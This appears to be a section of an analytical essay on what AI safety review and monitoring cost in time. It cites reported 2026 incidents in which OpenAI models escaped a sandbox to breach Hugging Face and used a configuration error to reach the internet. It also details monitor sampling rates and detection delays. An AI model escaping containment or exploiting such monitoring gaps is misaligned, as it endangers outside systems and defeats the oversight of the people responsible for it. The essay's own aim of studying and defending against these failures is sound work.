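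The risk is putting work in the wrong class, which can happen when its risk rating depends on another safeguard and that safeguard fails. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay inside a sandbox. The sandbox was the reason to regard the work as safe, but the models escaped from it.

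The second way is to start with automatic checks that need little compute. OpenAI uses small classifiers to flag suspicious activity and pass it to reviewing models that need more compute. Because the classifiers will miss some problems, OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity the classifiers cleared, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For frontier training runs, OpenAI skips the classifiers and sends activity straight to a reviewing model, so it gives up this saving on some of its riskiest work.

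A 5% sample works well for finding a type of failure that the classifiers often miss, but it will probably not catch a single event. If the classifiers miss 20 bad episodes, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one. If they miss only one, the chance is 5%.

Review can also run in parallel with training if the pipeline is confined to a simulator, although the department's plan holds training back until someone has approved the task. If half of the review day overlaps with the half-day of engineering, the cycle falls from 1.5 days to 1. A rejection would then waste some computing, and reviewers would find it harder to reject a reward once a policy trained on it had scored well.

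Parallel review is riskier when the agent can reach anything outside its sandbox. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The model therefore had up to 18 minutes before human review began, and an agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's Control Room limits the damage after a decision to stop the job. It also reduces availability somewhat, because no job can run while it is down. If it were down 0.1% of the time, research would stop for about nine hours a year.

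Pre-approved ranges of change remove the wait for routine updates but let the system drift in small permitted steps.

The last way to save review time is to review cases in batches. If half of each two-hour review goes on rereading the same background, four cases reviewed together take five hours instead of eight. At three arrivals a day, a case waits half a day on average for the batch to fill, and in the meantime the pipeline may build on a fault that nobody has seen. Large batches also bring back approval fatigue, so the reviewer should still record a separate reason for each case.

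All of these settings need adjusting in use. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found its first controls too strict after it restored limited internal access to a model it had withdrawn. It had made them conservative on purpose and later tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Starting strict slows work at first, but the interruptions are easier to count than the faults a lax check lets through.

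### What AI companies have paid

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of the time their safeguards took. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from producing output on its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

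OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as generating the output it monitors. If generating that output were the only bottleneck in a ten-day run and the company added no processors, the run would take 12 days. If monitored output accounts for 30% of a company's computing, the overhead is 6% of the total. The share varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

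The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after the September breach, when the model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI also used a large amount of computing power to run agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. Business Standard reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had restricted internet access. OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects at some point during its security work, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

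Anthropic acted later and says no incident prompted it. On November 30 it announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

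Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it won't use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a company produced such a model every three months, 14 days would be about 15% of the cycle and 90 days nearly all of it. The time wouldn't be completely lost, because people can still study the new model and use it for safety research during the wait.

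| Measure | What the figure measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Jobs that stopped for longer, and work that continued |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Computing, at about 20% of the model output monitored | Staff time, false alarms and delay |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days without training or evaluating its most capable models | Lost customers or revenue, and the computing spent on security tests |
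| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks before pretraining starts | How much later the finished model will appear |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days without one use of a new model | How much that use would have sped up research |

The two OpenAI pauses covered different work, so their combined length of 25 days means little. None of the figures shows how much harm the company avoided, so nobody can use them with the rule above to calculate whether the measures were worth the time.

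OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after it knew how the incident had happened, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. The September alert is better evidence because it came from a new event, although nobody knows what the model would have done next.

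Anthropic reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its delay. It is hard to tell whether that was worth six weeks without knowing how many of those issues an attacker could have used.

### Whether early checks save time

Some engineers would argue that safeguards don't slow work down, because a fault takes longer to fix the later someone finds it. The reward review supports this view, since it takes half a day and saves 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8 days on average. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a robot arm, automatic gates also left fewer failed stages to redo. OpenAI's experience in August is consistent with this too, as the company had to stop and inspect many kinds of work at once after the sandbox had already failed.

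The argument that review saves time works for faults that are common and that something else would catch later anyway. If fewer than about 8% of rewards had faults, the half-day review would take more time than it saved. A check against a rare disaster will nearly always slow the project down, but it is worth keeping because it could prevent that disaster. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner says in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that pacing means allowing enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, so a fixed delay is the wrong measure.

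### Competition and shared rules

A pessimist would expect competition to erode human review, however useful the checkpoints are. Review takes up the most time in an automated cycle, so a rival that skips it can release sooner. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, but that it would not do so lightly (*openai says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

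Anthropic has also loosened a voluntary commitment. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would trigger it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having published those warning signs. Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. This shows that a company can change a voluntary rule before it becomes inconvenient, but the report gives no evidence that competition caused the change.

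The events of 2026 are partly evidence against the pessimist. OpenAI paused in August, days after Anthropic had argued that Anthropic's safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In September, OpenAI held back a whole model version because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to safety chief Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic then announced its own delay within weeks of its stock market debut, when one might have expected investors to push for speed.

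Caution can also help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice led them to choose Anthropic. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that without a pause, OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers. Mowshowitz objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone to go faster.

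All of this evidence is about pauses that the companies announced. Safeguards would more likely erode through reviewers spending less time on each case, such as 96 minutes instead of two hours, and no AI company publishes figures that would show this. The pessimists may therefore be right about routine review, even though they were wrong about pauses in 2026. The traffic department can check for the problem by recording the time spent on each case and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch.

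The companies themselves want shared rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They had to decide on it without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. A company that stops alone for six weeks falls six weeks behind, but a rule that stops all of them prevents this among the companies it covers.

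That reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence of how large the problem is. OpenAI gives no figure for its competitive disadvantage, and a company that asks for limits on its rivals has an interest in describing that disadvantage as large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Karpf agrees that regulation shapes incentives and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

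Shared rules also need a shared measure, and the two companies propose different ones. OpenAI favors thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. Amodei proposes waiting periods, outside audits and letting governments block training. Business Standard notes that California's and New York's laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but don't limit how fast models may improve themselves. Rules that only require documents are also easy to game, and would reward companies for writing well rather than reviewing carefully. Mowshowitz doubts that a required risk report could be hard to fake, and argues that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and follows a different one.

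Competition matters less for the traffic controller, because no other city can take over the department's junctions. But the firms that sell such pipelines compete, and a bid that promises approval in an hour will look better than one that allows a day. The department can remove that advantage by specifying the checkpoints and the minimum review time in the call for bids.

### How little a low-risk use needs

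Most uses of reinforcement learning don't justify anything like OpenAI's measures. Suppose the department uses its pipeline to dim the lights in a parking garage when nobody is there. A bad policy might waste €1,000 of electricity before someone notices. If one policy in ten is bad and a reviewer catches 60% of them, a review saves €60 on average but costs €250 for two hours of an engineer's time, so the department should skip it. It should still keep an automatic rule that the lights stay on while anything is moving, because that costs almost nothing and prevents the one outcome that could hurt somebody, which is dimming the lights while people are there.

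The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, since its oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply to ordinary uses. But a low risk rating applies only to the use that was rated. If the garage later connects the same controller to the fans that clear exhaust fumes, a bad policy could poison people, so a two-hour review would be worth the time.
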